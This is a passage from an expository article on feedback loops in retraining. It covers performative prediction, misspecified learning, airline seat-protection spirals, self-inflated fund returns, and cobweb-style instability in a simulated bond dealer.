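performative gradient = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + ∫ ℓ(z; θ) · ∂p(z; θ)/∂θ dz

Here p(z; θ) is the probability density of the data when θ is deployed, and E is the average over those data. The first term is the ordinary gradient, which holds the data fixed, as a backtest does. The integral measures how the loss changes because the data respond to a change in θ. Refitting stops where the first term is zero, but at the optimum the sum of the two terms must be zero.

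For the cautious trader's score, the ordinary gradient is 1 − 0.3x, which is zero at 3.33%. The response term is −0.1x, since every extra unit of size lowers the gain on the whole position by 0.1. The sum, 1 − 0.4x, is zero at 2.5%. At the stable size of 3.33%, the backtest shows no room for improvement, but it omits the response term, which is −0.33 there, so a smaller position would score higher.

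To estimate the response term, Izzo and colleagues assume that the data follow a known type of distribution, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model. They then compare recent deployments to see how far the mean moved per unit change in the parameter. In a simulation of spammers adapting to a spam filter, full refitting swung between two poor models. Ordinary gradient steps settled, and the performative gradient reached a loss about 9% lower. In a simulated regression with a stable point far from the optimum, the loss fell by more than a factor of ten.

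These simulations fit the assumed distributions exactly, which market data would not. The method also needs the parameter to keep changing. If a trader's position barely changes from one round to the next, ordinary noise in the gains hides the effect. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), a follow-up by the same researchers, deals with data that depend on the population's earlier state as well as on the current model. This setting is closer to a market where impact takes days to fade.

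### Smaller steps and penalties

A learner can damp the loop by moving only a fraction k of the way to each refit. Near a stable point, this changes the feedback slope from b to 1 − k(1 − b). If the trader with b = −1.2 moves halfway, the slope becomes −0.1 and the trader settles almost at once. If b = 3, the new slope is 1 + 2k, which is above 1 for every k. Smaller steps can therefore stop overshooting, but they only slow a loop that runs away in one direction.

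A penalty on large parameters counters both kinds of instability but, unlike a smaller step, moves the resting point. In the example that swings between −1 and 1, adding aθ²/2 to the loss makes the refit equal to −εθ/a, so the loop settles whenever a is greater than ε. Perdomo and colleagues prove a more general version for smooth, convex losses that lack curvature. If ε is below 1, a suitable penalty makes refitting settle at a loss that exceeds the best possible loss by order √ε/(1 − ε).

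Zhong, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Nonlinear Performative Prediction*, reach a similar condition for classifiers with curved boundaries between classes. Refitting settles if εC is below 1, where C is the weight the user gives prediction errors relative to the penalty. They present this as a condition the user can control, because the user sets C. But they define ε through the errors of refitted models, which depend on C. Halving C may therefore not halve εC, and a very low C produces a model that depends little on the data.

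### Hardt's stable signals

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) makes the strongest recent case that retraining settles, because it covers feedback of any strength. Its main assumption is that some part of the outcome, which Hardt calls the stable signal, does not depend on the deployed model.

In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long visitors will watch each video. The stable signal, f\*, is the video's quality. The prediction affects the outcome because the platform displays a video more prominently when it predicts a longer watch time. Watch time is measured relative to a baseline, so it can be negative. If the platform deploys the predictor f(t) in round t, the average watch time is αf\* + b·f(t), where α is positive and sets the strength of the signal.

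The platform refits by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of δ times the squared prediction. For a video with average watch time y, it looks for the prediction p that minimises (p − y)² + δp². The derivative, 2(p − y) + 2δp, is zero at p = y/(1 + δ). Putting in the expression for average watch time gives

f(t+1) = (αf\* + b·f(t)) / (1 + δ)

This is the straight-line map from the first section, with slope b/(1 + δ) and a resting value of αf\*/(1 + δ − b). A loop that starts at any other value settles if and only if |b| is below 1 + δ. The table shows successive predictions for a single video with αf\* = 1 and a first prediction of 0.

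| b | δ | Slope b/(1 + δ) | Rounds 0 to 4 | Resting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0, 1, 4, 13, 40 | −0.5, not approached |
| 3 | 6 | 0.43 | 0, 0.14, 0.20, 0.23, 0.24 | 0.25 |
| −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63 | 0.4, not approached |
| −1.5 | 1 | −0.75 | 0, 0.5, 0.13, 0.41, 0.20 | 0.29 |

With b = 3, the loop diverges without a penalty and settles with a penalty of δ = 6. Each video's prediction settles at a quarter of its signal, so the platform ranks the videos correctly by quality. This holds whichever videos the platform shows more often, provided that every kind still appears in the data. Hardt extends the result to several other losses, including the usual one for yes-or-no outcomes, and applies the same idea to language models trained partly on generated text.

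The predictions themselves are far too low. At the resting value of 0.25, average watch time is 1 + 3 × 0.25, or 1.75, which is seven times the prediction. In general the outcome is 1 + δ times the prediction, so a stronger penalty makes the error larger. Hardt acknowledges that retraining recovers the direction of the signal but not its level, though the direction is enough for a platform that only needs to rank videos.

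When b is above 1, the stable point without a penalty has the opposite sign to the signal. A platform that predicted −0.5 for the video in the first row would see an average watch time of 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, exactly as predicted. It would also hide its best videos and promote its worst, and visitors' behaviour would confirm the ranking every time. The penalised model is far more useful here, even though all its predictions are wrong.

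### Measuring the feedback from two refits

Two consecutive refits are enough to measure b in this model. The signal is the same in both rounds, so it cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the next:

b = (1 + δ) · (f(t+2) − f(t+1)) / (f(t+1) − f(t))

In the first row of the table, the predictions rise by 1 and then by 3, so b is 3. This works even if the loop does not settle. The platform can then find the signal from αf\* = (1 + δ)f(t+1) − b·f(t) and calculate the stable point without further rounds.

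The cautious trader, whose first three positions were 5%, 2.5% and 3.75% of volume, could do the same. The changes are −2.5 and 1.25, which gives b = −0.5 and a stable size of 3.33%. But if the pattern's gain without any trading had risen from 1% to 1.2% just before the last backtest, for reasons unrelated to the trader, the third position would have been 4.75% and the estimate of b −0.9. Hardt notes that the formula stops isolating the feedback once the signal or the feedback changes over time. In a real backtest, chance patterns alone would change the apparent signal at every refit, so a trader could learn very little from two refits.

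### Normalising instead of penalising

If only the ranking matters, the platform can rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment, without choosing a penalty or knowing b. Hardt proves that this recovers the signal's direction for any positive α and any b of zero or more, unless the first predictor points in exactly the opposite direction. If φ is the angle between the deployed predictor and the signal, each round multiplies tan(φ/2) by at most b/(α + b). With α = 1 and b = 3, this factor is 0.75, so a predictor that starts at right angles to the signal, and is therefore uncorrelated with it, is within about 6.5 degrees of it after ten rounds.

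The proof does not cover negative feedback, which is the relevant case for a trader whose purchases use up the gain they were meant to capture. The method can fail there. Suppose α = 1, b = −1.5, and the deployed predictor already equals f\*. The refit is f\* − 1.5f\*, or −0.5f\*, which becomes −f\* after rescaling. The next refit is 2.5f\*, which rescales to f\*. The platform would alternate indefinitely between the correct ranking and its reverse.

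### What a trader's stable signal would be

The natural candidate for a trader's stable signal is the gain a pattern would produce if the trader did not trade, which is 1% in the running example. If the cautious trader follows the same rule in several equally liquid stocks, each position settles in proportion to this signal, at 3.33% of volume per percentage point of gain. A higher risk charge has the same effect as Hardt's penalty. Doubling the charge corresponds to δ = 1 and changes the 12% trader's slope from −1.2 to −0.6.

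Knowing the direction is worth less to a trader than to a video platform, because positions in the right proportions can still be too large, and the trader pays for the excess through its own price impact. Impact also differs between stocks. Suppose one stock has an untouched gain of 1% and the usual impact of 0.1 points per 1% of volume, while another has a gain of 0.9% and an impact of only 0.02. The same rule settles at 3.33% of volume in the first and 4.09% in the second, so the weaker signal gets the larger position. Hardt's formulas allow for feedback that varies in this way, and they show that the stable point need not be a simple multiple of the signal. The reversal is sensible here because the second stock is cheaper to trade, but a larger position no longer implies a stronger signal.

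A stable signal may also not exist. The exchange-traded funds that van der Beck and colleagues studied earned part of their returns because their own purchases pushed up prices. If a fund's entire return came from this effect, α would be zero, and a strong enough penalty would correctly shrink the predicted return to zero. Normalising would instead preserve whatever the fund had started with.

### Why choosing the best window is different

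Neither theory covers the momentum trader whose window never settled, so the simulation is compatible with the theorem. Choosing the best of many windows breaks the smoothness assumptions about both the trader's choice and the market's response. A backtest score usually has many peaks when plotted against the window, so the best window can jump after a tiny change in prices, and no finite modulus bounds its sensitivity to them. The market's response can jump as well, because lengthening the window by one tick can reverse the trader's whole position.

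Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which such a jump keeps retraining from settling. The outcome is 1 if the deployed parameter is below ½ and 0 otherwise, and each refit sets the parameter to the last outcome. The parameter then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and there is no stable point.

A trader can restore smoothness by spreading its trading over several windows and penalising concentration. In the previous section's example with windows of 20, 60 and 200 days, a trader who always chose the best window kept cycling through them. Suppose the trader instead gives each window a share of the time and maximises the average backtest profit minus a/2 times the sum of the squared shares. Equal shares are now a stable point, and each refit multiplies the distance from them by √7/a, or about 2.65/a, as long as no share reaches zero. With a = 4, a trader who starts with only the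 20-day window moves to shares of 25%, 75% and 0%, then to about 6%, 38% and 56%, and spirals in towards a third each. With a = 2, equal shares would still be a stable point, but refitting would move the shares away from it.

The charge gives the trader a reason to keep equal shares even when all three windows score the same. It doesn't reduce earnings in this example because every window earns 3 while in use, but if one window were truly better, the charge would reduce earnings by keeping some of the trading in the worse ones.

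### When the world also changes by itself

In a real market, the trader does not cause most of what changes between two backtests. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data as a mixture in which a share s comes from an outside source and the rest comes from the distribution map. The outside source does not depend on the deployed model, though it may change from round to round. The contraction factor becomes (1 − s)εβ/γ. A loop with a factor of 1.2 would settle if a quarter of its data came from a constant outside source, since 0.75 × 1.2 is 0.9.

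If the outside source changes, the stable point moves with it and the learner follows behind. Suppose the stable point moves one unit per round. By Lee and Zrnic's inequality, the deployed parameter ends up at most 2 units behind with a factor of 0.5, and at most 10 units behind with a factor of 0.9. They express this lag as regret, the total extra loss compared with deploying each round's stable point. Their bound on regret grows in proportion to the total distance the stable point travels.

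They tested this in a simulation based on credit records of 30,000 people. A larger share of outside data reduced the regret from refitting when the outside source stayed fixed, but increased it when the source jumped at random each round. Outside data can therefore steady or unsettle a loop, depending on how fast they change.

Hardt shows that if the signal and the feedback repeat periodically, a sufficiently damped loop settles into a single periodic path. This makes it harder to interpret a parameter that keeps moving. A trader whose window lengthened every winter and shortened every summer might be following the seasons, without any unstable feedback. Mizuta and colleagues ruled out this explanation by replaying the same random numbers in every run, but nobody can do that with a real market.

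A trader might try to use the same effect to damp the loop, by adding prices from before it began trading to each backtest. Suppose half of the cautious trader's record shows the untouched gain of 1%. The feedback slope falls in size from 0.5 to 0.25, so the loop settles faster. But it now settles at 4% of volume, even further above the optimal 2.5%, and the score in live trading drops from 1.11 to 0.8.

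## The case that the loop settles on a wrong answer

The loop may settle on a poor parameter, because a stable point need not be optimal. On the third view of the loop, this is the usual danger. A trader whose window changes at every refit can see a reason to distrust the backtest. Once the window settles, the backtest agrees with the live results and the trader no longer has that reason, even if another window would earn far more.

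Economists study this problem as misspecified learning. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the true process. A backtest that ignores the trader's own impact is misspecified whenever the trader moves prices, because it has no parameter for that effect. The clearest example of the problem comes from airline seat sales.

### An airline that learns to sell cheap tickets

Suppose an airline offers a high and a low fare on the same flight. It stops selling low-fare tickets when only ℓ seats are left, and keeps those for customers who pay the high fare. This number, ℓ, is the protection level. Protecting one more seat pays as long as the high fare, f1, times the chance of selling the seat at that fare exceeds the low fare, f2. The standard formula, Littlewood's rule, therefore chooses ℓ so that

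H(ℓ) = 1 − f2/f1

where H(ℓ) is the probability that high-fare demand is no more than ℓ. If the manager treats demand as a known number, the rule protects exactly that many seats.

The manager estimates demand from high-fare sales on earlier flights. This works if each customer wants only one of the two fares. But some customers buy the low fare when it is available and pay the high fare when it isn't, so high-fare sales depend on how many cheap tickets the airline offered. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, study what happens when the manager overlooks this.

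In an invented example, a plane has 100 seats and the fares are 300 and 100. The first 100 people to enquire are 50 leisure travellers, who will pay only the low fare, and 50 flexible travellers, with the two groups evenly mixed in the order they enquire. Ten business travellers come last and always buy high-fare tickets. The manager protects all 100 seats on the first flight, and on each later flight protects as many seats as the airline sold at the high fare on the previous one.

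| Flight | Seats protected | Low-fare sales | High-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 18,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 40 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 25 | 14,500 |
| Resting point | 20 | 80 | 20 | 14,000 |

On the second flight, the first 40 people buy low-fare tickets, and 20 of them are flexible travellers who would have paid 300. The other 30 flexible travellers and the ten business travellers find the low fare closed and buy high-fare tickets. The manager sees 40 high-fare sales and protects only 40 seats next time.

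The manager's forecasts improve with each flight. High-fare sales fall short of the number of protected seats by 40 on the first flight, then by 20, 10 and 5. At the resting point the forecast is exactly right and the plane is full, yet the airline earns 4,000 less than it did on the first flight, when 40 seats were empty. In the terms used earlier, the retraining map is ℓ(t+1) = 10 + 0.5·ℓ(t), and its feedback slope of 0.5 is well within the range where refitting settles.

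*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, an earlier summary of the research (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), includes a simulation with random demand. The plane again has 100 seats, the fares are 1 and 0.7, and on average 50 customers of each type enquire. The best protection level is 95. The manager wrongly believes that there are no flexible customers and that the other two types number 75 each, which leads to a level of 70. Going by these arrival rates, ignoring the sales data and keeping the level at 70 would earn about 91 per flight, compared with 96 or 97 at best. But the manager keeps adjusting the level to recorded sales, so it falls towards zero, the worst possible value, and revenue falls to about 71.

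The protection level falls further than in the table because the manager measures demand by sales. High-fare sales can hardly exceed the number of protected seats, so the sales record almost never shows that the airline could have sold more. Counting the customers it turned away would correct this error but not the underlying one, since the protection level fell in the table even though everyone who wanted a high-fare ticket got one.

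The spiral doesn't always occur, and Cooper and colleagues derive conditions under which it does. If the 50 flexible travellers in the table were ordinary leisure travellers, the manager would observe a high-fare demand of 10 on the first flight and find the best protection level after one refit. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, van Ryzin and McGill prove that a simple rule for adjusting protection levels to past sales converges to the best ones. Their proof makes the usual assumption that demand for one fare doesn't depend on whether the other is on sale. Kleywegt and colleagues write that some practitioners know of the effect, but their own evidence consists of proofs and simulations, so it is hard to say how much money airlines have lost to it.

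### Beliefs that fit the data they produce

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) gives a general definition of the points where misspecified learners can settle. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, the learner's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and those beliefs, which may be false, fit the data from its actions at least as well as any others its model allows.

For the formal version, let σ(x) be the share of the time that the learner takes action x. Let Q(y|x) be the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Qθ(y|x) the probability according to the learner's model with parameter θ. The misfit of θ is

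K(σ, θ) = Σx σ(x) · Σy Q(y|x) · ln[Q(y|x) / Qθ(y|x)]

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the model's probabilities for action x are exactly right, and positive otherwise. The shares σ form a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ about θ such that

1. every action with σ(x) above zero has the highest expected payoff under μ, and
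2. μ gives positive probability only to values of θ that minimise K(σ, θ).

The ordinary Nash equilibrium has the same first condition, but its second condition requires correct beliefs. The definition here uses K because a learner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule ends up, after enough data, believing only in the values of θ that minimise K.

K weights each action by how often the learner takes it, so an action the learner never takes has no weight. The model can be badly wrong about that action without fitting any worse. This is why the airline's forecast is perfect. With 20 seats protected, the manager's model correctly predicts 20 high-fare sales. It would also predict 20 sales with 60 seats protected, when the true number is 40, but the manager can't discover this error from flights with 20 protected seats.

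The cautious trader from the first section is in the same position. That trader holds 3.33% of daily volume and sees a gain of 0.67%, exactly what a model with a constant gain of 0.67% predicts. The trader who puts in 12% of daily volume per percentage point of gain also has a Berk-Nash equilibrium, at 5.45%, but overshoots it at every refit. Esponda and Pouzo prove that games with finitely many actions and outcomes always have at least one equilibrium, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it converges.

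A wrong model can still lead to the right action. In one of their examples, a worker choosing how hard to work misunderstands a progressive income tax. To put numbers on it, suppose effort x brings an average income of x and costs the worker x²/2, and the tax on an income of z is z²/4. The tax on one more unit of income is then about x/2, and the tax as a share of total income is about x/4. The best effort solves 1 − x/2 = x, which gives 0.67. A worker who believes in a single flat rate on all income estimates that rate as x/4 and settles at 0.8, which is too much work. Another worker believes in a fixed charge plus a constant rate on each unit earned. This is also wrong, but the constant rate that fits best is x/2, so this worker settles at 0.67. The second worker's model is right about the tax on an extra unit of income, which is the only part of the tax that affects the choice of effort.

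A learner can falsely confirm its own mistake even when its actions have no effect. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones, although each performance is pure chance. If the instructor criticises everyone below average and performances follow a normal distribution, criticised students improve next time by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, and praised students get worse by as much. An instructor who doesn't expect more ordinary results to follow extreme ones will conclude that criticism works, and will start to criticise some above-average performances too. An investment firm that replaced its strategy after every bad year would see the same kind of evidence that replacing strategies works.

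### One mistaken monopolist, three outcomes

A learner with a wrong model may never settle. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) describes a monopolist with a wrong model of demand whose price never comes to rest. Esponda and Pouzo give a version that is easy to check by hand. The monopolist can charge 2 or 10, and on average sells 34 units at the lower price and 2 units at the higher one. There are no costs, so the lower price earns 68 on average and the higher price only 20. The monopolist believes that average sales at price x are a − bx, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values, a = 42 and b = 4, lie outside these ranges.

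After a period at a price of 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3x. It gives the correct sales at that price but predicts 10 units at a price of 10, which would earn 100. The monopolist therefore raises the price to 10 and sells 2 units instead of the predicted 10. Every permitted line that fits this result predicts at least 26 units at a price of 2, so the monopolist lowers the price again. If each refit uses only the latest period, the price alternates forever.

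The next table adds two invented variants in which the monopolist allows different lines. The true line is outside the limits in all three cases.

| Permitted a | Permitted b | Next price after 2 | Next price after 10 | Outcome | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 to 40 | 3 to 3.5 | 10 | 2 | alternates | 44 |
| 33 to 40 | 3.4 to 3.5 | 2 | 2 | settles on the better price | 68 |
| 7 to 40 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 10 | 10 | settles on the worse price | 20 |

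In the third row, the monopolist believes that customers hardly respond to price. A model such as the line 10 − 0.8x fits perfectly at a price of 10, where it predicts the 2 units that the monopolist sells. But it predicts only 8.4 units at a price of 2, so cutting the price looks pointless. The monopolist in the second row earns more than three times as much with a model that never fits the sales exactly. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the learner has settled on the right answer.

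The monopolist in the first row can do much better by pooling the sales from all past periods. To analyse this, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, track how often the learner has taken each action. If s(t) is the share of the first t periods at the lower price, then

s(t+1) = s(t) + (c − s(t)) / (t+1)

where c is 1 if the monopolist charges 2 in the next period and 0 otherwise. When the share is above 35/36, the best-fitting line favours a price of 10 and the share falls. When it is below 35/36, the line favours a price of 2 and the share rises. The share therefore settles at 35/36, the only Berk-Nash equilibrium here, although the price itself never stops changing. The monopolist earns 66.7 on average, nearly as much as the best possible 68. In this example, permanent restlessness costs very little, while the confident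 monopolist in the third row loses 48 every period.

Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which these shares never settle. But Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions converge for a class of misspecified learners who can vary their actions continuously and whose beliefs can be summarised by a single number. A trader choosing a position size may be close to this class, but a trader choosing among look-back windows, where the best choice can jump, is closer to Nyarko's monopolist.

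### Profits at a price the buyer has pushed up

Investment funds usually value their holdings at the latest market price, so a fund's measured profit includes the effect of its own purchases. *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation* works out by how much this overstates what the fund could get for them. By the square-root rule, after the fund has sold q of its Q shares, the price is down by I·√(q/Q), where I is the impact of selling the whole holding. Averaged over the sale, the fund loses two thirds of I, so the holding is worth

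V = p · Q · (1 − 2I/3)

where p is the market price before the sale.

Suppose a fund buys 5% of a company's shares, which in a typical stock is about ten days' trading volume. With a daily volatility of 2% and Y set to 1, the buying pushes the price up 6.3%, from 100 to 106.3. The fund pays 104.2 per share on average, so at the market price it shows a profit of 2.1 per share. If it then sold everything, it would receive 101.8 on average and lose 2.4 per share. This assumes that no news arrives and that the price stays at 106.3 until the sale begins. If the impact of the purchases fades first, the loss is larger.

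A backtest on the resulting prices would credit the strategy with the whole rise to 106.3, and the strategy would appear to succeed as long as the fund kept buying.

Borrowing makes the error more dangerous. A fund's leverage is the value of its holdings divided by its own capital. While the fund is buying, the rising price adds to its capital on paper, so its leverage appears lower than it would without impact. A fund with leverage λ loses all its capital if its holdings lose 1/λ of their value. Since selling costs 2I/3, the fund cannot sell all its holdings without going bankrupt once λ·I exceeds 3/2. For a holding of ten days' volume, the paper puts this limit at a leverage of about 25 for shares in Microsoft and 16 for shares in Krispy Kreme, a much smaller company. The market price does not reflect the danger until the fund has started to sell.

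### Funds that inflate their own returns

The best market evidence for false confirmation is in *Self-Inflated Funds* (van der Beck, Bouchaud and Villamaina, 2025), a revised version of the exchange-traded fund study described in the first section. It uses the daily holdings of 1,146 US equity funds from 2017 to 2024. When investors put money into such a fund, it nearly always buys more of the same stocks that day, so its holdings and inflows show how much of each stock it bought.

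Their central measure is fund illiquidity, I. It is the extra share of a day's trading volume that a fund buys when it receives a 1% inflow, compared with a fund that holds the same stocks in proportion to their trading volume. It was 4.2 for the ARK Innovation ETF, a large fund of technology shares, and averaged 0.27 for funds that track an index. The part of a fund's return that comes from its own inflows is then

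self-inflated return = θ · f · I

where f is the inflow as a percentage of the fund's assets and θ is the price impact of buying 1% of daily volume. With a θ of 0.1 percentage points, a 1% inflow raises the ARK fund's return by 0.42% that day. Funds could reduce the effect by moving into more heavily traded stocks as they grow, but they hardly do so. A fund that grows by 1% lowers the illiquidity of its portfolio by less than 0.1%.

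Inflows and returns might also rise together because investors buy ahead of good news, so the researchers compared liquid and illiquid funds. Returns hardly varied with the same day's inflows among the most liquid tenth of funds, but rose steadily with them among the most illiquid tenth. From this difference, the researchers estimated that buying 1% of a stock's daily volume raises its price by 5 to 10 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Inflows might still carry better information in illiquid funds, which would bias the estimate. When the researchers ran an additional test for this, their main estimate fell only from 8.4 to 6.6 basis points.

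They then divided each fund's past return into a part inflated by its own purchases and those of other funds holding the same stocks, and a remainder they call fundamental. The remainder also includes luck and the rewards for taking risk, so it isn't a pure measure of skill. As in the earlier version, both parts attracted new money. Over the following weeks, an extra 1% of fundamental return brought in about 0.8% in new money, and an extra 1% of inflated return brought in about 1.8%. When the researchers replaced the inflated part with random numbers of the same size, the effect disappeared.

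These figures give a rough estimate of the feedback slope. In the ARK fund, an inflated return of 1% attracts an inflow of about 1.8%, which buys an extra 7.4% of daily volume and raises the return by another 0.74%. The slope is therefore about 0.74, and an initial rise would be nearly four times as large by the time the loop settled. For the average index-tracking fund, the slope is only about 0.05. The ARK estimate is probably too high, since it assumes that impact grows in proportion to order size and never fades, but it still suggests that a loop can amplify a price rise considerably without becoming unstable. Investors would then see a larger fund with an excellent record, even though nothing had changed at the companies it held.

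The evidence for what happens later comes from a different dataset, the quarterly holdings of US mutual funds from 2000 to 2024. Here an inflated fund is one that has beaten the market by at least 50% and has a fund illiquidity above 1. Stocks that were more than 5% owned by such funds later had returns as low as −30%. The paper's introduction gives this figure for the following three years as a whole, but its chart labels the returns as annual, which would mean a loss of about two thirds over three years. Stocks owned by funds that only had high inflows or high returns did not show the same fall, which supports the explanation that the inflated funds had pushed prices too high.

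The fund-level result is in the same direction but rests on only 193 observations. Among funds that had beaten the market by at least 50%, those with fund illiquidity one standard deviation higher earned about 5 percentage points less per year over the next three years.

This is good evidence that investors mistake price impact for skill, but weaker evidence about backtests. The loop in the study runs through investors' money, and nobody searches recorded prices for the best parameter. A firm that refits a strategy may also know exactly what it bought and when, which most fund investors do not. Much of the inflation came from other funds buying the same stocks, which is not self-impact in the strict sense. Inflation made monthly returns differ between funds by about 1.2 percentage points (one standard deviation), but a fund's own purchases alone accounted for only about 0.3. A fund that corrected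 only for its own trades would therefore miss most of the inflation.

The later losses also mean that prices eventually correct the false answer, but the correction can be slow. The revised study finds no significant reversal of the impact in the first 20 days, a slower fade than van der Beck and colleagues reported in 2024. Stocks with heavy inflated ownership did not do significantly worse in the next quarter either. A trader who refitted every quarter on the latest quarter's returns could therefore have held these stocks through several refits before the returns showed the error. The airline manager never gets such a correction, because the records don't show a flexible traveller who buys a cheap ticket as a lost high-fare sale.

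## How strong feedback must be before settling fails

According to Mizuta and colleagues, a trader whose orders move prices must re-optimise forever, but the convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues implies that this loop of re-optimising can settle while feedback stays below a threshold. If so, gradually increasing the feedback should show where settling fails. Economists worked out such a threshold for farm prices in 1930, and a 2026 study tested one in a simulated financial market of bond dealers.

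### Farm prices

Farmers must decide how much to plant before they know the price at harvest. In the cobweb model, they expect last year's price to continue. After a year of high prices they plant a lot, and the large harvest brings the price down. They then plant little, and the price goes back up. On a chart of supply and demand, the path of price and quantity looks like a cobweb. Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, traces the model to Henry Schultz, Jan Tinbergen and Umberto Ricci, who each published a version in 1930.

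Suppose that buyers take d0 − d·P(t) in year t and farmers supply s0 + s·P(t−1), where P is the price. Setting the two equal gives

P(t) = (d0 − s0)/d − (s/d) · P(t−1)

This is a straight-line map with slope −s/d, so its modulus is s/d. Prices settle if farmers respond less strongly to price than buyers do. The swings grow if farmers respond more strongly, and stay the same size if the two responses are equal. Ezekiel (1938) called these cases convergent, divergent and continuous.

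Ricci applied the model to potatoes. The American economist Henry Moore had estimated that a one-unit rise in price reduced demand by 0.702 units and raised the next year's supply by 0.801. The modulus is therefore 1.14, so any disturbance would grow by 14% a year, although Moore had assumed that this market would return to equilibrium. Ricci also found that a slight change to the supply curve made the swings shrink. With a modulus so close to 1, the estimates could hardly establish whether the market was stable.

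Real farmers did not follow the model closely. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler found in 1935 that British pig breeders responded immediately to profits. In 1989, C. P. Wellford ran laboratory markets with supply and demand chosen to make the swings grow. Prices still approached the equilibrium, though they varied more than in the stable version. People can notice that they keep making errors by relying on last year's price. An automatic refit to the latest data has no such check, so the cobweb may describe a trading algorithm better than a farmer.

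### A dealer that refits its quotes

*REFLEX* (Nagarajan and Ashok, 2026) derives a cobweb from the profits of a corporate bond dealer. A client who wants to trade asks the dealer for a price. The dealer buys slightly below its estimate of the bond's value and sells slightly above it, and the distance on either side is the half-spread, h. Some clients know something about where the price is heading, and the dealer tends to lose on trades with them. A smaller h attracts more clients, both informed and uninformed. If the dealer fits its quoting model to past trades, each quote therefore affects the data used to set the next one.

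With some constants grouped together, the volume from ordinary clients is A·e^(−kh), and the volume from informed clients is

τ(h) = B + f·C·e^(−ch)

The gain, f, sets how strongly informed clients respond to the quote. At each refit the dealer chooses the h that maximises

J(h; T) = P · [h·A·e^(−kh) + h·T − ψT − w(h − h_ref)² − R(h)]

T is the informed volume, which the refit holds fixed at the level the last quote attracted. The dealer earns h on every unit it trades and loses ψ on each informed unit. The last two terms are a charge for deviating from a usual half-spread, h_ref, and the cost of the risk in holding bonds. P converts everything to money.

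The feedback slope follows in four steps.

1. At the refitted half-spread, the slope of J with respect to h is zero.
2. One more unit of informed volume raises that slope by β = P, because the dealer expects to earn h on it.
3. Widening the quote lowers the slope at the rate γ = P·[2w + A·k·e^(−kh)·(2 − kh) + λ], where λ is the curvature of R. One more unit of informed volume therefore widens the refitted quote by β/γ.
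4. Widening the deployed quote by one unit drives away ε = f·C·c·e^(−ch) units of informed volume.

A dealer that widens its quote by one unit will therefore tighten it by εβ/γ at the next refit, so the modulus is m = εβ/γ. Suppose a quote 1 cent wider drives away 6 informed trades, and the refit tightens the quote by 1 cent for every 10 informed trades that disappear. The modulus is then 0.6 and the loop settles. If the wider quote drove away 12 trades, the modulus would be 1.2.

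The three symbols are the same as in the general theorem, but here they are slopes at a particular half-spread instead of worst-case bounds. A worst-case product above 1 only removes a guarantee, whereas a slope above 1 at the resting point means that the loop moves away from it. P appears in both β and γ and cancels, so the scale of the dealer's profits doesn't matter. The loss on informed trades, ψ, doesn't matter either, because the refit treats the number of informed trades as fixed and ψ drops out at the first step. The dealer widens its quote after a rush of informed clients because it expects to charge the same clients more, not because it recognises that they are costly.

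### Where the formula was too optimistic

The formula leaves out some features of the simulated market, including liquidity that rises with the dealer's own trading and a cap on informed volume. To measure the modulus, Nagarajan and Ashok ran the market at a slightly tighter and a slightly wider quote with the same random numbers, and compared the two refits. If quotes 0.1 apart led to refits 0.04 apart, the modulus would be 0.4. They made this comparison for seven values of f, with eight sets of random numbers for each.

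At f = 2, the formula predicted a modulus of 0.426 and the median measurement was 0.390, a gap of 8%. The formula was less accurate at the threshold, which it placed at f = 4.70, whereas the measured modulus passed 1 at about f = 3.17. At f = 4, a dealer who relied on the formula would have expected the loop to settle, but the measurements showed that it was unstable there.

Liquidity explains most of the error. The dealer's own trading raised the liquidity factor, which multiplies both kinds of volume, from 1 to about 2.3. With that value, the formula gives a threshold of 2.8 to 3.0. But a dealer can learn the value only by trading, so the formula loses its main advantage, which was that a dealer could use it before deployment. Measuring ε directly is also difficult. At f = 5, three methods gave estimates as different as 0.51, 4.01 and 4.58, partly because they measure different things.

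The figure of 3.17 comes from measurements at the half-spread the dealer was using at the time, but a modulus determines whether a loop settles only if it is the slope at the resting point. As f rises, the resting half-spread widens, and at a wide quote there are few informed clients left to drive away. At settings close to the simulator's defaults, the modulus at the resting point levels off at 0.61 and never reaches 1, so a small disturbance there would die out. The measured crossing shows that refits overreact at the quote in use, but not that quotes would swing forever.

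This defensive widening also means that strengthening the cause of the feedback does not always strengthen the feedback. When Nagarajan and Ashok made the informed clients better informed, the measured modulus rose from 0.08 to 1.83, then fell to 0.67 because the dealer had moved to wide quotes.

They also applied the formula to market data from 1990 to 2026. The largest ε at which refitting stayed stable was about 4.4 times smaller in crises than in calm markets for investment-grade bonds, and about 4.3 times smaller for riskier bonds. But quotes are so much wider in a crisis that the modulus at observed half-spreads fell from 0.85 to 0.14 for investment-grade bonds. On these figures, refitting comes closest to instability when markets are calm or normal.

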